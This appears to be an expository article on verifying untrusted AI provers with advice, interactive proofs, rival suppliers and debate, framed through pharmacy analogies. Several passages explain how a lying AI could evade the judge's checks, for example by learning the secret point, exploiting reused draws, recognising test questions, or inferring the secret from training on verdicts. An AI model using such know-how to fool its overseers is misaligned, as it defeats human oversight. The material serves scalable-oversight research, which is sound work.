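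1. Suppose P/poly contains NP. For each n there is then a polynomial-size circuit C that finds a working setting for every satisfiable formula of n bits.
2. The AI sends a description of C before anyone chooses a formula.
3. When a formula x arrives, the judge runs C on it, substitutes the resulting setting into x and answers yes if the formula comes out true.
4. With the right circuit, the judge answers yes to every satisfiable formula. If x is unsatisfiable, no setting works, so no circuit can cause a false "yes".
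5. For any other problem in NP, the judge first translates the question into a formula. The length of the formula may vary, so the AI sends one circuit for each length that can occur.

The judge checks only the circuit's output for the case at hand, not the circuit as a whole. In the pharmacy, a tool would propose a treatment for any patient, and a pharmacist would check each proposal against the list of dangerous interactions.

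Most complexity theorists expect that P/poly does not contain NP. If so, ONP is smaller than NP, and an AI that gives a separate witness for each case can help with problems that no single handbook covers. ONP probably still contains problems outside P. Goldreich and Meir prove that it does if the analogue of P ≠ NP holds for programs whose running time is at most 2^(cn) steps for some constant c.

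### Right answers or none

In Aaronson, in *What is the name of this post?*, readers were invited to name a class that treats "yes" and "no" alike. It is now called YP. A problem is in YP if there is a polynomial-time program M such that:

- for every n, some string a_n of polynomial length makes M(x, a_n) correct for every x of n bits;
- for every x and every string y, M(x, y) is either the correct answer or "don't know".

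A commenter on the post pointed out that a problem is in YP exactly when both it and its complement (the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped) are in ONP. The judge can ask for two universal witnesses, one for each answer, and report "don't know" if neither works.

A lying AI can stop this judge from answering, but it can't make the judge answer wrongly. It can also choose which questions the judge fails to answer. A handbook might work for every routine prescription and give "don't know" only for rare emergencies, so the hospital wouldn't discover the gap until an emergency. The judge can verify only that the advice string works for the question at hand, though Fortnow at first read the definition as saying that the judge can verify the advice itself.

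*A Full Characterization of Quantum Advice* (Aaronson and Drucker, 2010) defines a stricter class, YP*, in which the test of the advice must not depend on the input x. Suppose the judge has to say whether 2^n − 1 has a prime factor no larger than x. For n = 67, the AI sends 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The judge multiplies them, checks that the product is 2^67 − 1 and runs a primality test on each. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so no false list can pass. The judge can then answer any of the 2^67 possible questions by comparing x with the smaller factor.

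This kind of test is harder to find when the advice is a random string. Suppose a program tosses coins and never gives a wrong answer, but sometimes answers "don't know". By the counting argument in Adleman's theorem, a single sequence of tosses works for all questions of n bits, and a bad sequence at worst produces "don't know". Problems that such programs solve are therefore in YP. YP* also requires a quick way to confirm in advance that a sequence will work for all 2^n questions, and there is no obvious way to do this. A hospital would much prefer YP*, because it could reject a bad handbook before seeing any patients.

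Hirsch and Volkovich (2026), in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, describe schemes of this kind with three components. A generator produces a string from n alone, a tester accepts or rejects the string without seeing the question, and a decoder uses it to answer a question x. Every string that the tester accepts must work for all questions of length n. Both P/poly and YP* allow any generator, but only YP* has a tester, which must run in polynomial time. In oversight terms, the AI could be the generator, an auditor the tester and the pharmacist the decoder. If the auditor tests the handbook properly, the pharmacist can rely on it regardless of who wrote it.

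### Questioning the AI before the case arrives

A judge can verify far more if it can question the AI. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a prover can establish in a conversation with a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins. An honest prover persuades the judge with probability at least 2/3, and a dishonest one does so with probability at most 1/3. Adi Shamir completed the proof that IP = PSPACE.

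Goldreich and Meir define OIP by splitting the judge's work into two stages. First the judge talks to the prover, and both know only the length n. Then the conversation ends, the question x arrives, and the judge answers it using whatever the first stage produced. They prove that

OIP = IP ∩ P/poly.

To see why OIP contains every problem in the intersection, suppose the AI has a circuit C_n that solves the problem for all questions of n bits. It sends C_n and claims that the circuit never errs. A program with polynomial memory could test this claim by going through all 2^n questions, working out each answer and comparing it with the circuit's. The claim is therefore a PSPACE question, so by Shamir's theorem the AI can prove it to the judge in a conversation. The judge keeps C_n if persuaded and otherwise keeps a circuit that always answers no. The AI can be switched off before x arrives.

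The converse follows from the counting argument in Adleman's theorem, with the outcome of the first stage in place of the coin tosses. If the judge repeats the conversation often enough, at least one outcome leads to the right answer to every question, and that outcome can serve as trusted advice.

The theorem covers every problem in PSPACE that has short advice. For example, an AI could prove to a judge how many primes have at most n bits, so the judge would no longer need a trusted source for this number. The coin tosses are essential because if the judge's questions were predictable, the AI could send all its replies at once, and OIP would shrink to ONP.

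The drawback is that, in the general protocol, an honest AI may need exponential time to prove a claim about 2^n questions. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the AI's computing power. For 200-bit questions, that much computation is infeasible, so a handbook can be correct and provable in principle even though no AI that could exist is able to prove it.

A company might also want its AI to certify a handbook without revealing anything useful, but this is rarely possible. Goldreich and Meir consider a zero-knowledge version of OIP, in which the judge, given any question whose answer is yes, could produce a convincing imitation of the conversation without the AI. If such questions are easy to find, the judge could pick one, imitate the conversation and use the result to answer the real question, with no help beyond random coin tosses.

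### Two rival suppliers

A hospital could also buy handbooks from two competing companies. The corresponding class is O2P, which Chakaravarthy and Roy introduced in 2006. One prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no", but each must choose its string knowing only n. A problem is in O2P if there is a polynomial-time program V and, for every n, a pair of polynomial-length strings y_n and z_n such that:

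- if the answer to x is yes, then V(x, y_n, z) = 1 for every z;
- if the answer to x is no, then V(x, y, z_n) = 0 for every y.

An honest supplier of y_n guarantees only the "yes" answers. But if each company supplies both strings, one honest company is enough, even if the judge doesn't know which one it is. Let company A send y_A and z_A, and company B send y_B and z_B. The judge pairs each company's "yes" string with the other's "no" string and computes p = V(x, y_A, z_B) and q = V(x, y_B, z_A).

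- If p = q, their common value is the answer.
- If p = 1 and q = 0, company B must be dishonest, because its correct strings would have made q = 1 on a "yes" question and p = 0 on a "no" question. The judge answers V(x, y_A, z_A).
- If p = 0 and q = 1, the same reasoning rules out company A, and the judge answers V(x, y_B, z_B).

Rivalry helps most when the correct advice is the best of all the candidate strings. Suppose the advice is the shortest route through n towns, where a rule in the judge's program gives the distances and alphabetical order breaks ties. Nobody knows a quick way to certify that a route is the shortest, but comparing two routes is easy, so the judge will keep the shortest route if either company sends it. Problems with advice of this form make up a class called OMIN, which is contained in O2P. For each problem in OMIN, a polynomial-time comparison orders all candidate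 strings of a given length, and the smallest is the correct advice.

O2P contains ONP and BPP. Gajulapalli and colleagues prove that for every k, it also contains a problem that no circuits of size n^k can solve. So if we limit the size of a lone judge's circuit to any fixed power of n, there is a problem which that judge can't solve, but which a judge allowed a larger polynomial amount of computation could solve with help from rival suppliers. Unlike most separations in this area, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

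This assumes that at least one supplier is honest and has the right advice strings. As with panels of judges, using two copies of the same model does not ensure this.

### Which classes might coincide

As of December 2026, several basic questions about these classes are open, including whether ONP contains every problem in both NP and P/poly. The proof that ONP = NP when P/poly contains NP turns a circuit that gives correct answers into one that finds witnesses. This is always possible for the hardest problems in NP, such as satisfiability, but may not be possible for others. For such a problem, an AI could have a short method that answers every question correctly but no single short string that proves all its "yes" answers.

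Goldreich and Meir also ask about NP problems in which the answer is yes for all but polynomially many questions of each length. Trusted advice can simply list the exceptions, as in the toxicity registry. An untrusted list of 500 exceptions is much less useful, because it doesn't show that the other compounds were correctly left off. It is unknown whether some other string could always prove all the "yes" answers at once. Gajulapalli and colleagues show that one can if the exceptions all lie in a small set that has a uniform description across lengths.

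Hirsch and Volkovich also ask whether OMIN contains all of ONP and whether it equals O2P. Hirsch (2026), in *A note on input-oblivious unambiguous hierarchies*, discusses a special case of the first question. OMIN contains a problem in ONP if, for each length, no string except the universal witness works for any "yes" question of that length. Hirsch also proves that, for these problems and a hierarchy built on them, a program with an NP oracle could compute the advice from n alone.

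Proving that OMIN does not contain ONP, or that it does not contain O2P, would be a major result because it would also prove that P/poly does not contain NP. Hirsch and Volkovich prove that if P/poly contained NP, the polynomial hierarchy would equal OMIN, which would then contain both ONP and O2P.

### Facts that no computation settles

ONP, YP, OIP and O2P all lie inside PSPACE, so a program could answer any question in these classes without the AI, given enough time. When a judge checks a handbook by these methods, the AI can supply stored computation or lucky random bits, but not new facts about the world or halting bits.

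The obstacle for facts about the world does not depend on the details of these classes. Suppose a compound is toxic in one possible world and harmless in another, and nothing the judge has seen distinguishes the two. In the first world, an honest AI says that the compound is toxic, and the judge believes it. In the second, a lying AI could send the same messages, and the judge, having the same evidence, would wrongly believe it. More computing time, more coin tosses or a longer conversation would not help.

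Adding a rival supplier does not help either. In both worlds, company A might say that the compound is toxic and company B that it is harmless. Company A is honest in the first world and company B in the second, but the judge receives the same two handbooks in both, so it cannot tell which one to believe. Competition works for shortest routes because the judge can compare the lengths of the proposed routes, but it has no similar way to choose between two claims about a compound.

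The first pharmacist therefore can't learn about the drug's side effect from an untrusted AI's argument alone. The pharmacist also needs evidence from a trusted source, such as a laboratory test or clinical trial records. The AI can still say where to look, as it did when it cited a blood test in the patient's chart.

### Trusted answers in place of trusted advice

The judge may need some trusted information, but the handbook itself can come from an untrusted source. Aaronson and Drucker show that the judge can accept such handbooks if it has a trusted list of test questions and the answers each handbook must give.

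The simplest plan would be to use a list of tests that only the correct handbook can pass, but that list may have to be enormous. We can adapt an example from Aaronson and Drucker to the registry. Suppose that no compound is toxic, and that the possible handbooks are the correct one and 1,048,576 others, each wrongly naming a different compound as toxic. The judge would have to test all 1,048,576 compounds to rule out every wrong handbook.

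The judge can instead ask for three handbooks with known mistakes. The first must list compound 5 as toxic, the second compound 70 and the third compound 900. The judge can identify each handbook with a single test question, because only one possible handbook lists compound 5, and likewise for 70 and 900. No compound is listed in more than one of the three, so their majority verdict is always correct.

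The majority-certificates lemma extends this trick to any finite set S of possible answer tables. For every table f in S, there are about n lists, up to a constant factor, each with a number of questions proportional to log |S|. Exactly one table in S passes each list, and the majority of these tables agrees with f on every question. If the judge runs a program M with a bits of advice, S contains the tables that M can produce, so log |S| is at most a. The proof has four steps:

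1. Choose any probability distribution over questions, and draw about 6.6a questions from it. For some draw, the correct answers rule out every table in S that disagrees with f on more than a tenth of the distribution.
2. If several tables remain, pick a question on which they disagree and require the less common answer. This removes at least half of them. After at most a repetitions, one table is left, and it agrees with f on at least nine tenths of the distribution.
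3. Since this works for every distribution, the minimax theorem of game theory gives a single random way of choosing lists that works for every question. Whichever question we pick, the table that passes the list answers it correctly with probability at least 0.9.
4. Draw enough lists in this way that the majority is wrong about any given question with probability below 2^-n. Some fixed choice of lists is then right about all 2^n questions.

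The judge's trusted material does not become shorter. For 40-bit codes and 40,000 bits of advice, this proof gives 55 lists of about 303,000 questions each. At 41 bits for each question and its answer, 85 megabytes of trusted lists replace 5 kilobytes of trusted advice. For 20-bit codes, the lists would contain more than two million answers, about twice the number of compounds in the registry. Shorter lists may exist, but a counting argument limits the saving. The lists determine f, so if S contains 2^a tables, some tables need lists totaling at least a bits.

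The counting limit applies when the AI has unlimited computing power. Against a weaker AI, a judge could keep a trusted 256-bit hash of the correct handbook and reject any copy with a different hash. But someone trustworthy must have had the whole handbook to compute the hash.

Preparing the lists is also difficult. The required answers include deliberate mistakes, like the false entry for compound 5, so a laboratory can't produce them just by testing compounds. Aaronson and Drucker give no efficient way to find the lists. With laboratory results alone, the judge gets a weaker guarantee. By the reasoning in the first step, a random sample of about 66,000 compounds would almost certainly expose every 10,000-bit handbook that is wrong about more than a tenth of the registry, even if the AI sees the sample before writing the handbook. A handbook that passes could still be wrong about 100,000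 compounds.

Aaronson and Drucker needed the lemma for quantum computers, where the exchange is more valuable. Quantum advice is a physical state, and nobody knows whether an ordinary string of polynomial length can always replace it. They extended the lemma to prove that trusted quantum advice is exactly as powerful as trusted ordinary advice combined with an untrusted quantum state.

For ordinary advice, the lemma can reduce the judge's computation. Instead of running M on each handbook, the judge can let untrusted machines run it, compare their answers with the lists and take a majority. A circuit in AC0 can do the judge's remaining work. But the lemma's guarantee holds only if each machine answers every question from one fixed handbook. An AI system that recognised the test questions could answer those as required and lie about the rest. A judge who runs M avoids this problem, because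 a handbook that treats the test questions specially still produces one of the tables in S, and the lists already exclude every table but the intended one.

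## Checking an expert with a small amount of secret knowledge

A judge can vet an untrusted handbook with a trusted list of tests, but in general the list is at least as long as the handbook. The judge can manage with much less trusted material if it is random and hidden from the AI. With private random advice, someone the judge trusts draws a string from a probability distribution before the question arrives. The AI, acting as the prover, knows the distribution but not the string drawn.

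Aaronson introduces this setting by continuing the story of the student whose wise adviser is too busy to hear any student's question. The student turns to a brilliant colleague, who has heard the question and knows the answer but would rather take the credit and may lie. The student hopes to use the adviser's general but reliable help to check the colleague's specific claims. If we read the story as one about oversight, the student is the judge, the colleague is an AI system, and the adviser is whoever prepares the judge before the case.

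### When the colleague does all the talking

In Aaronson's story the colleague refuses to take questions and only lectures. Suppose that the adviser sends a bits and the colleague w bits. The following protocol lets the student check any entry of any truth table:

1. The adviser divides the table into blocks of w bits and stretches each block with an error-correcting code, so that any two different blocks differ in a large share of their coded positions.
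2. The adviser picks one coded position at random and gives the student that position, along with the bit that each coded block has there.
3. Once the question is known, the colleague sends the whole block that contains the answer.
4. The student encodes the block and compares its bit at the secret position with the adviser's. If they match, the student reads the answer from the block.

Changing even one entry of a block changes many of its coded bits, and the colleague does not know which bits the student will check.

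For the registry of 2^20 compounds, we can use 1,024 blocks of 1,024 bits and an error-correcting code that expands each block to 16,384 bits, so that the encodings of any two different blocks differ in more than a third of their positions. If the student checks three random positions, they accept a false block with probability at most (2/3)^3, or about 30%. The adviser sends 3,114 bits and the colleague sends 1,024. Without the colleague, the student would need at least 85,673 bits from the adviser. If compounds have 40-bit codes and the adviser sends 40,000 bits, the same method requires the colleague to send about 83 million bits, or 10 megabytes, to answer one question.

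If the student has time to read the whole table, the adviser can send much less. We can treat the registry's table as a polynomial with 32,768 coefficients of 32 bits each, with all arithmetic modulo a prime just above 2^32. The adviser picks a random point and sends the student that point and the polynomial's value there, 66 bits in total. The colleague then sends the full table, and the student checks that its polynomial has the same value at that point. Two different polynomials of degree at most 32,767 agree at no more than 32,767 points, so a false table passes with probability at most about one in 131,000. Unlike a trusted hash, this check works even against a colleague with unlimited computing power, as long as the colleague does not know the 66 bits.

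Aaronson proves that a(w + 1) must be at least of order 2^n, so either the adviser or the colleague must send an exponentially long message. The proof removes the colleague:

1. Suppose that a protocol errs with probability at most one third. Give the student 25(w + 1) independent draws from the adviser instead of one, and let the student judge each message by majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a false message now succeeds with probability at most 2^(−2(w + 1)), and an honest one fails no more often than that.
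2. Instead of listening to the colleague, the student tries all 2^w possible messages and answers yes if any of them is convincing.
3. If the correct answer is yes, an honest message exists and convinces the student with probability at least 3/4. If the correct answer is no, the chance that any message does so is at most 2^w × 2^(−2(w + 1)), which is at most 1/4.
4. The student is now right with probability at least 3/4 on every question, using 25a(w + 1) bits of advice and no colleague. To predict one bit with probability p takes at least 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) with logarithms to base 2. As Lin and de Wolf (2025), in *Getting almost all the bits from a quantum random access code*, explain, this applies to all the entries at once. For p = 3/4 it comes to about 0.189 bits per entry, so a(w + 1) is at least about 2^n/133.

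Step 2 may take the student a very long time, but the bound on advice holds however long it takes. For 20-bit questions, the bound is about 7,900, far below what the protocol uses. For 40-bit questions, it is about 8.3 billion. If the adviser and the colleague could then send only 40,000 bits each, a(w + 1) would be about 1.6 billion, which is below the bound, so no protocol could handle every table. Quantum messages would not help much, since Aaronson proves a lower bound of order 2^n/n^2 for them.

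Secrecy also matters little in this version. Suppose the student has enough draws to reduce the risk of accepting a false message below 2^−(n + w) for each pair of a question and a message. There are 2^(n + w) such pairs, so some fixed list of draws catches every false message on every question, even if the colleague has read the list. *A Qubit, a Coin, and an Advice String Walk Into a Relational Problem* (Aaronson, Buhrman and Kretschmer, 2023) notes that on yes-or-no problems, a judge working alone with random advice can solve exactly the problems in P/poly, so making the advice random gains nothing there either.

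### When the student can ask one question

The student can do far better by asking the colleague one question that depends on the adviser's secret. Raz, in *Quantum Information and the PCP Theorem*, proved this for a judge with quantum advice who exchanges ordinary messages with the prover. Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur-Merlin Communication*, adapted the protocol to ordinary computers. Their simplest version has five steps:

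1. Everyone agrees on a prime q larger than n + 1 and does all arithmetic modulo q. There is exactly one polynomial F in n variables that gives the correct answer wherever all the variables are 0 or 1, and in which no variable has a power above 1. The degree of F is at most n.
2. The adviser picks a random point r, with n coordinates between 0 and q − 1, and gives the judge r and F(r).
3. When the question x arrives, the judge treats its bits as the coordinates of a point and sends the prover the line through x and r. The judge describes the line in a way that does not single out r.
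4. The prover replies with a polynomial h in one variable, of degree at most n, which is supposed to give the values of F along the line.
5. The judge rejects unless h has the value F(r) at the point r. If it does, the judge takes the value of h at x as the answer.

In the rare case where r and x are the same point, the judge already has the answer.

Consider a tiny registry of four compounds with two-bit codes, where 01 and 10 are toxic and 00 and 11 are safe. With q = 11, the polynomial is

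F(u, v) = u + v − 2uv.

F equals the table's entries at the four points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Its values at the other 117 points have no pharmacological meaning, but they depend on the table. If the adviser draws r = (2, 5), the judge receives this point and the value F(2, 5) = 7 − 20 = −13, which is 9 modulo 11.

The judge now has to decide whether compound 10 is toxic. The line through (1, 0) and (2, 5) consists of the 11 points with v = 5u + 6, and the judge sends this equation. An honest prover substitutes it into F and replies with

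h(u) = u^2 + 5u + 6.

The judge checks that h(2) = 20, which is 9 modulo 11, as it should be. It then computes h(1) = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, and concludes that the compound is toxic.

To convince the judge that compound 10 is safe, a prover must send a different polynomial, with the value 0 at u = 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points. The prover knows that r is on the line and is not (1, 0), but the other ten points are equally likely. The judge therefore accepts a false answer with probability at most 1/5. For example, 10u^2 + 8u + 4 is 0 at u = 1 and agrees with the true polynomial at u = 3 and u = 4. At u = 2 it gives 5 instead of 9, so the judge rejects it.

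In general, the probability of accepting a false answer is at most n/(q − 1). In the tiny registry, the secret takes 12 bits and the whole table takes only four, but the secret grows much more slowly than the table as questions get longer. For 20-bit questions and q = 2,003, the secret is 21 numbers of 11 bits each. For 40-bit questions, we can take q = 4,001. Both choices keep the probability to at most 1%.

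| Help available | Advice, n = 20 | Prover's message, n = 20 | Advice, n = 40 | Prover's message, n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prover | At least 85,673 bits | None | At least 90 billion bits | None |
| Prover only lectures | 3,114 bits | 1,024 bits | 39,993 bits | 83 million bits |
| Prover answers one question | 231 bits | 231 bits | 492 bits | 492 bits |

The protocol works because the values of F at points on a line constrain one another. A judge who knew F at any three points of the line in the example could work out the quadratic without a prover. The adviser cannot supply three points on the right line, because the line depends on the question. The prover therefore supplies F's values along the whole line, and the judge checks them against the one value they already know. *PDQP/qpoly = ALL* (Aaronson, 2018) proves a related result that needs no prover, because the judge has a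 hypothetical power to keep sampling points on the line from a single piece of random advice.

### A check for every yes-or-no problem

The protocol doesn't use any property of the truth table, so it works for every yes-or-no problem. Let IP(2)/rpoly be the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can check with private random advice of polynomial length, by sending the prover one message and receiving one reply. If ALL is the class of all yes-or-no problems, then

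IP(2)/rpoly = ALL.

ALL includes the halting problem and others that no program can solve. Raz stated the result for quantum advice, and Aaronson pointed out that the proof doesn't need quantum mechanics. Aaronson adds that results of this kind "should make any complexity theorist a little queasy". One reason is that giving two classes the same kind of advice can reverse which one contains the other. Without advice, a program with polynomial memory can solve every problem in IP(2). If both have private random advice, the judge can solve every problem with a prover's help, but the counting bound still limits the program with polynomial memory, which has no prover.

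The earlier argument about two possible worlds that look the same to the judge does not apply here, because changing one entry of the table changes F at nearly every point. The judge's secret number would therefore almost certainly differ between the two worlds. The number is evidence about every compound, though the judge cannot decode it alone.

The judge's message has to depend on the secret. In public-coin protocols, which complexity theorists also study, the judge may send only random bits unrelated to its advice. Without advice, these protocols are as powerful as ordinary ones with the same number of messages, up to a small constant. With private random advice and two messages, they can solve only problems in NP/poly, those whose "yes" answers have witnesses that a judge with ordinary advice can check. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that an earlier lower bound did not account for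 this difference. The bound seemed to show that a judge with little memory could not efficiently check a single entry of a large table in a few messages, but the proof covered only judges whose messages did not depend on the question.

The method can also answer questions more like those a pharmacist would ask, such as which case in a judge's collection of past cases is most similar to a new patient. Chakrabarti and colleagues use a table that lists, for every possible case and every distance, how many past cases lie within that distance of it. The prover names a past case, and the judge uses the protocol to look up two entries, one to confirm that the named case is in the collection and one to confirm that no past case is closer to the patient. The lookups need separate secret points, and q has to be larger than the number of past cases because the entries are now counts.

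### Preparing the secret

Someone trustworthy must process the whole table to compute F(r). For the toxicity registry, a laboratory would have to test all 1,048,576 compounds before the adviser could produce the judge's 231 bits. The protocol saves the judge storage but does not reduce the number of experiments. The full table is small enough to store anyway, so a judge would have little reason to use the protocol for a registry of this size.

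But the adviser doesn't have to store the table. F(r) is a sum with one term for each entry, so a program can choose r, read the entries one at a time and keep a running total. A judge that sees all the data once can therefore act as its own adviser. *Stream Verification* (Thaler, 2015) surveys protocols for clients who see a huge body of data once and later rely on an untrusted cloud company to answer questions about it. This approach works for 40-bit questions, where the table has about a trillion entries, but reading 2^200 entries is impossible. The honest prover faces a similar limit, since its reply also depends on the whole table, but the theorem ignores the time either one needs.

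The adviser's table must also match the AI's exactly. Suppose the adviser's table for the 20-bit registry has one wrong entry, and an honest AI answers from the correct table. The two polynomials differ at about 99% of all points, so the judge would reject about 99% of the AI's answers, including those about compounds on which the tables agree. An AI that knew about the mistake could pass by answering from the adviser's table, but the judge would then accept the wrong entry. The protocol therefore checks whether the AI agrees with the adviser, and it checks the truth only if the adviser's whole table is correct. An error-free table becomes less plausible as the registry grows.

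These requirements rule out the cases that most concern researchers in scalable oversight, where nobody knows how to do the task. *How to Avoid Debate* lists as an open problem one version in which the verifier doesn't have a description of the computation it wants to check. Private random advice does not solve this problem, because it requires a trusted source that already has all the answers. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar principle with less trusted data. The prover carries out most of the evaluations of an AI model, and the verifier checks the prover's claims using examples it obtained independently. This seems closer to what an overseer could do in practice, although such proofs establish only that a claim is approximately right.

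### Keeping the secret

If the prover learns r, the protocol gives no protection. In the tiny registry, a prover who knows that r = (2, 5) can send 6u^2 + 2u + 3. This polynomial equals the required 9 at u = 2 and gives the false answer 0 at u = 1, so the judge always accepts it.

No cleverer protocol can avoid this problem, because random advice that the prover sees is no better than ordinary advice. For a question x and a draw r, let p(x, r) be the highest probability with which a prover who knows r can get the judge to answer yes. Averaged over all draws, p(x, r) is at least 2/3 if the correct answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. The counting argument from Adleman's theorem shows that some list of 50n draws keeps the average of p(x, r) at 7/12 or more for every "yes" question of length n, and at 5/12 or less for every "no" question. That list serves as the ordinary advice a_n. The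 judge picks a draw from the list at random and runs the protocol with it. Even if the prover sees this draw, the judge answers yes with probability at least 7/12 when that is correct and at most 5/12 when it isn't, and repeating the protocol widens the gap.

With two messages, the class shrinks from ALL to NP/poly. The proof fails for secret draws because p(x, r) lets the prover choose a different lie for each r, but a prover who doesn't know r must tell the same lie for every r on the line.

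The judge also cannot safely use a draw twice. Suppose the judge in the tiny registry next asks about compound 01 and sends the line v = 2u + 1. The prover already has the line v = 5u + 6, and the two lines cross only at (2, 5). The prover can find this point before it replies, so even the second answer is unsafe. If the judge instead repeats the same question, it sends the same line, but this is also risky if the prover learns the verdict. Each rejected lie can rule out two of the ten possible points, so after four rejections the fifth lie is certain to succeed.

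The simplest remedy is to use a new draw for each question. An allowance of 10,000 bits holds 43 independent draws for the 20-bit registry, and 40,000 bits hold 81 for 40-bit questions. Raz also shows how to ask several questions with one draw if the judge knows them all in advance. For two questions, the judge sends a plane that contains both questions and r, and the prover replies with a polynomial in two variables. The length of the reply grows exponentially with the number of questions.

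A judge can reuse its secret in some protocols that are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In a particularly simple one that Thaler describes, the verifier digitally signs each entry of the table as it goes by and gives the entry and its signature to the prover. To answer a question later, the prover returns the entry with its signature. For the toxicity registry, an AI system would store about 67 megabytes of 64-byte signatures, and the judge would need only a short public key to check them. Only the signing key would have to stay secret from the AI. If we assume that the AI can't forge signatures, this is a much more practical way to look up toxicity results than Raz's protocol, and a mistake in one entry would not affect the others.

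*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* studies proof systems in which the verifier can return the prover to an earlier state. This could be done with an AI prover because its operators can control how it runs. If they restored it to the same state before each question, it would never see two lines together, so the judge could use the same draw several times. The risks of accepting a false answer would still add up, and the AI would have to be prevented from keeping notes, communicating with other copies or learning from the judge's verdicts. This application of rewinding to Raz's protocol is not a result from the paper.

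### An AI trained on the judge's own sources

An AI system can learn from the same textbooks and databases as the adviser without weakening the check. The protocol requires an honest prover to know the whole table, and the prover may also know exactly how the adviser chooses r. The protocol by Dwork and colleagues required the judge to consult more stored data than the AI could hold, whereas here the AI can hold everything except 231 random bits.

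However, a human judge's knowledge is rarely like those bits. A pharmacist's expertise comes mostly from textbooks, guidelines and published trials, and isn't selected at random. An AI system that has read the same material can probably predict much of what the pharmacist knows. It is therefore safer to model such expertise as ordinary advice that the prover can read. Private random advice is a better model of a secret test that somebody prepares for the judge.

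The test must also be hard to predict. If some points are more likely than others, a lying AI can choose a polynomial that is correct at the 20 most likely points on the line, and its chance of success is the total probability of those points. If the AI has narrowed r down to 20 points on the line, it always succeeds. A test that uses "random" numbers a person picks from memory may therefore give much less protection than the 1% risk suggests.

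Operators can prevent leaks through the training data by drawing r after training has ended, if the adviser still has the table or can go through it again. But further training on the judge's verdicts would leak r. If the judge keeps the same r and the training rewards answers that it accepts, the AI may learn to give false polynomials that are correct at r, even if r never appears in its training data. For a single 20-bit question, each rejected lie rules out up to 20 of the 2,002 possible points, so about 100 rejections would be enough to locate r. To prevent this, the operators would need to draw a new r for every training example, and each draw requires another calculation over the whole table.

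A judge cannot get the same protection by secretly memorising a few ordinary facts. Suppose a pharmacist knows the true toxicity of one random compound in the registry and asks the AI for the whole table. If the AI lies about a single compound, the pharmacist has only about a one-in-a-million chance of knowing that compound's toxicity and catching the lie. Raz's protocol works because changing any entry in the table changes the polynomial at almost every point, and human memory does not store facts in this way.

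## Adding debaters to a judge with advice

A judge can get reliable help from two AI systems that argue against each other, even if the judge's advice is public. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits of such a debate the judge has to read. Their theorem about PSPACE/poly describes which problems a judge with both advice and debaters can decide.

### How much of a debate the judge reads

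Let f be a yes-or-no function on n-bit questions. Given a question x, Alice argues that f(x) = 0, Bob argues that f(x) = 1, and they take turns writing bits. A deterministic judge then reads some bits of the question and the transcript, choosing each position based on what it has already read, and names a winner. A debate works for f if, on every question, the debater with the correct answer can win whatever the other writes. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ such that some debate works for f with the judge reading at most ℓ bits. The bits the judge reads from the question count towards ℓ, but the transcript can be arbitrarily long.

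A judge who reads at most ℓ bits per run can read at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible runs, because each bit it reads can at most double the number of positions it might read next. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, those positions must include every one of them, so DQC(f) is greater than log₂ n.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues get an upper bound using cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single step. Suppose a circuit of s gates, each with at most two inputs, computes f.

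1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate, which takes log s bits.
3. The judge reads the name, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if he named the output gate and Alice wrote 1 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

If f(x) = 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. If f(x) = 1, a list with no mistakes would end in 1, so Alice must either write a 1 for the output or make a mistake at some gate. Hence

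DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

For example, suppose that 16 drugs form eight dangerous pairs, and that the 16 bits of x record which of them a patient takes. Eight AND gates test the pairs, and seven OR gates combine the results into one output, which is 1 if there is any danger. The judge reads seven bits: four that name a gate, one for the value Alice gives it, and two for its inputs. Suppose the patient takes both drugs in the sixth pair, but Alice claims there is no danger. If she writes 0 for the sixth AND gate, Bob names that gate, and the judge finds a 0 in her list and two 1s in the patient's record. If she writes 1 there but 0 for the OR gate that it feeds, Bob names the OR gate. Wherever she puts the error, the value she writes for at least one gate won't match that gate's inputs.

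Because this circuit is shallow, the judge can use another method that reads only five bits. The debaters start at the output and work down. At each OR gate, Bob picks the input that he says is 1, and at the AND gate, Alice picks the drug that she says the patient does not take. The judge reads Bob's three choices, Alice's one choice and one bit of the patient's record. The judge needs at least five bits because four can reach only 15 positions and there are 16 drugs. In general, this method reads one bit more than the circuit's depth, which can be far too many for a deep circuit. For a circuit with n = 1,000, a depth of 1,000 and a million gates, it reads 1,001 bits, while cross-examination reads 23.

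For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge needs to read at most 43 bits if the problem's circuit has n^2 gates, and 63 if it has n^3. They also give a figure of about 20 bits for problems of any complexity, but that is log n, the least a judge could read if every bit of the question matters. All these numbers are tiny compared with a million. It will be hard to prove that any natural problem needs much more than the minimum, because showing that a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would also show that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best bound they cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

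Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the amount of a debate that a judge must read as unstudied, but *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) had already addressed it. It proved that a judge who tosses about log n coins on a question of n bits needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate, and that such judges can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. This count leaves out the bits of the question, which the judge may read in full, and when the correct answer is no, the judge may wrongly say yes with probability up to one half. If bits of the question count, tossing coins reduces the reading very little. Suppose two questions differ in one bit and have opposite answers. The debaters can produce the same transcript for both, so only a judge who reads that bit can tell them apart. Brown-Cohen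 and colleagues use this to show that a judge who is right at least two thirds of the time must read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit question. A pharmacist who already knows the patient's chart is more like the 1995 judge, whose reading of the question isn't counted.

### Where the advice enters

Now let f stand for a family of functions, one for each n. The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)},

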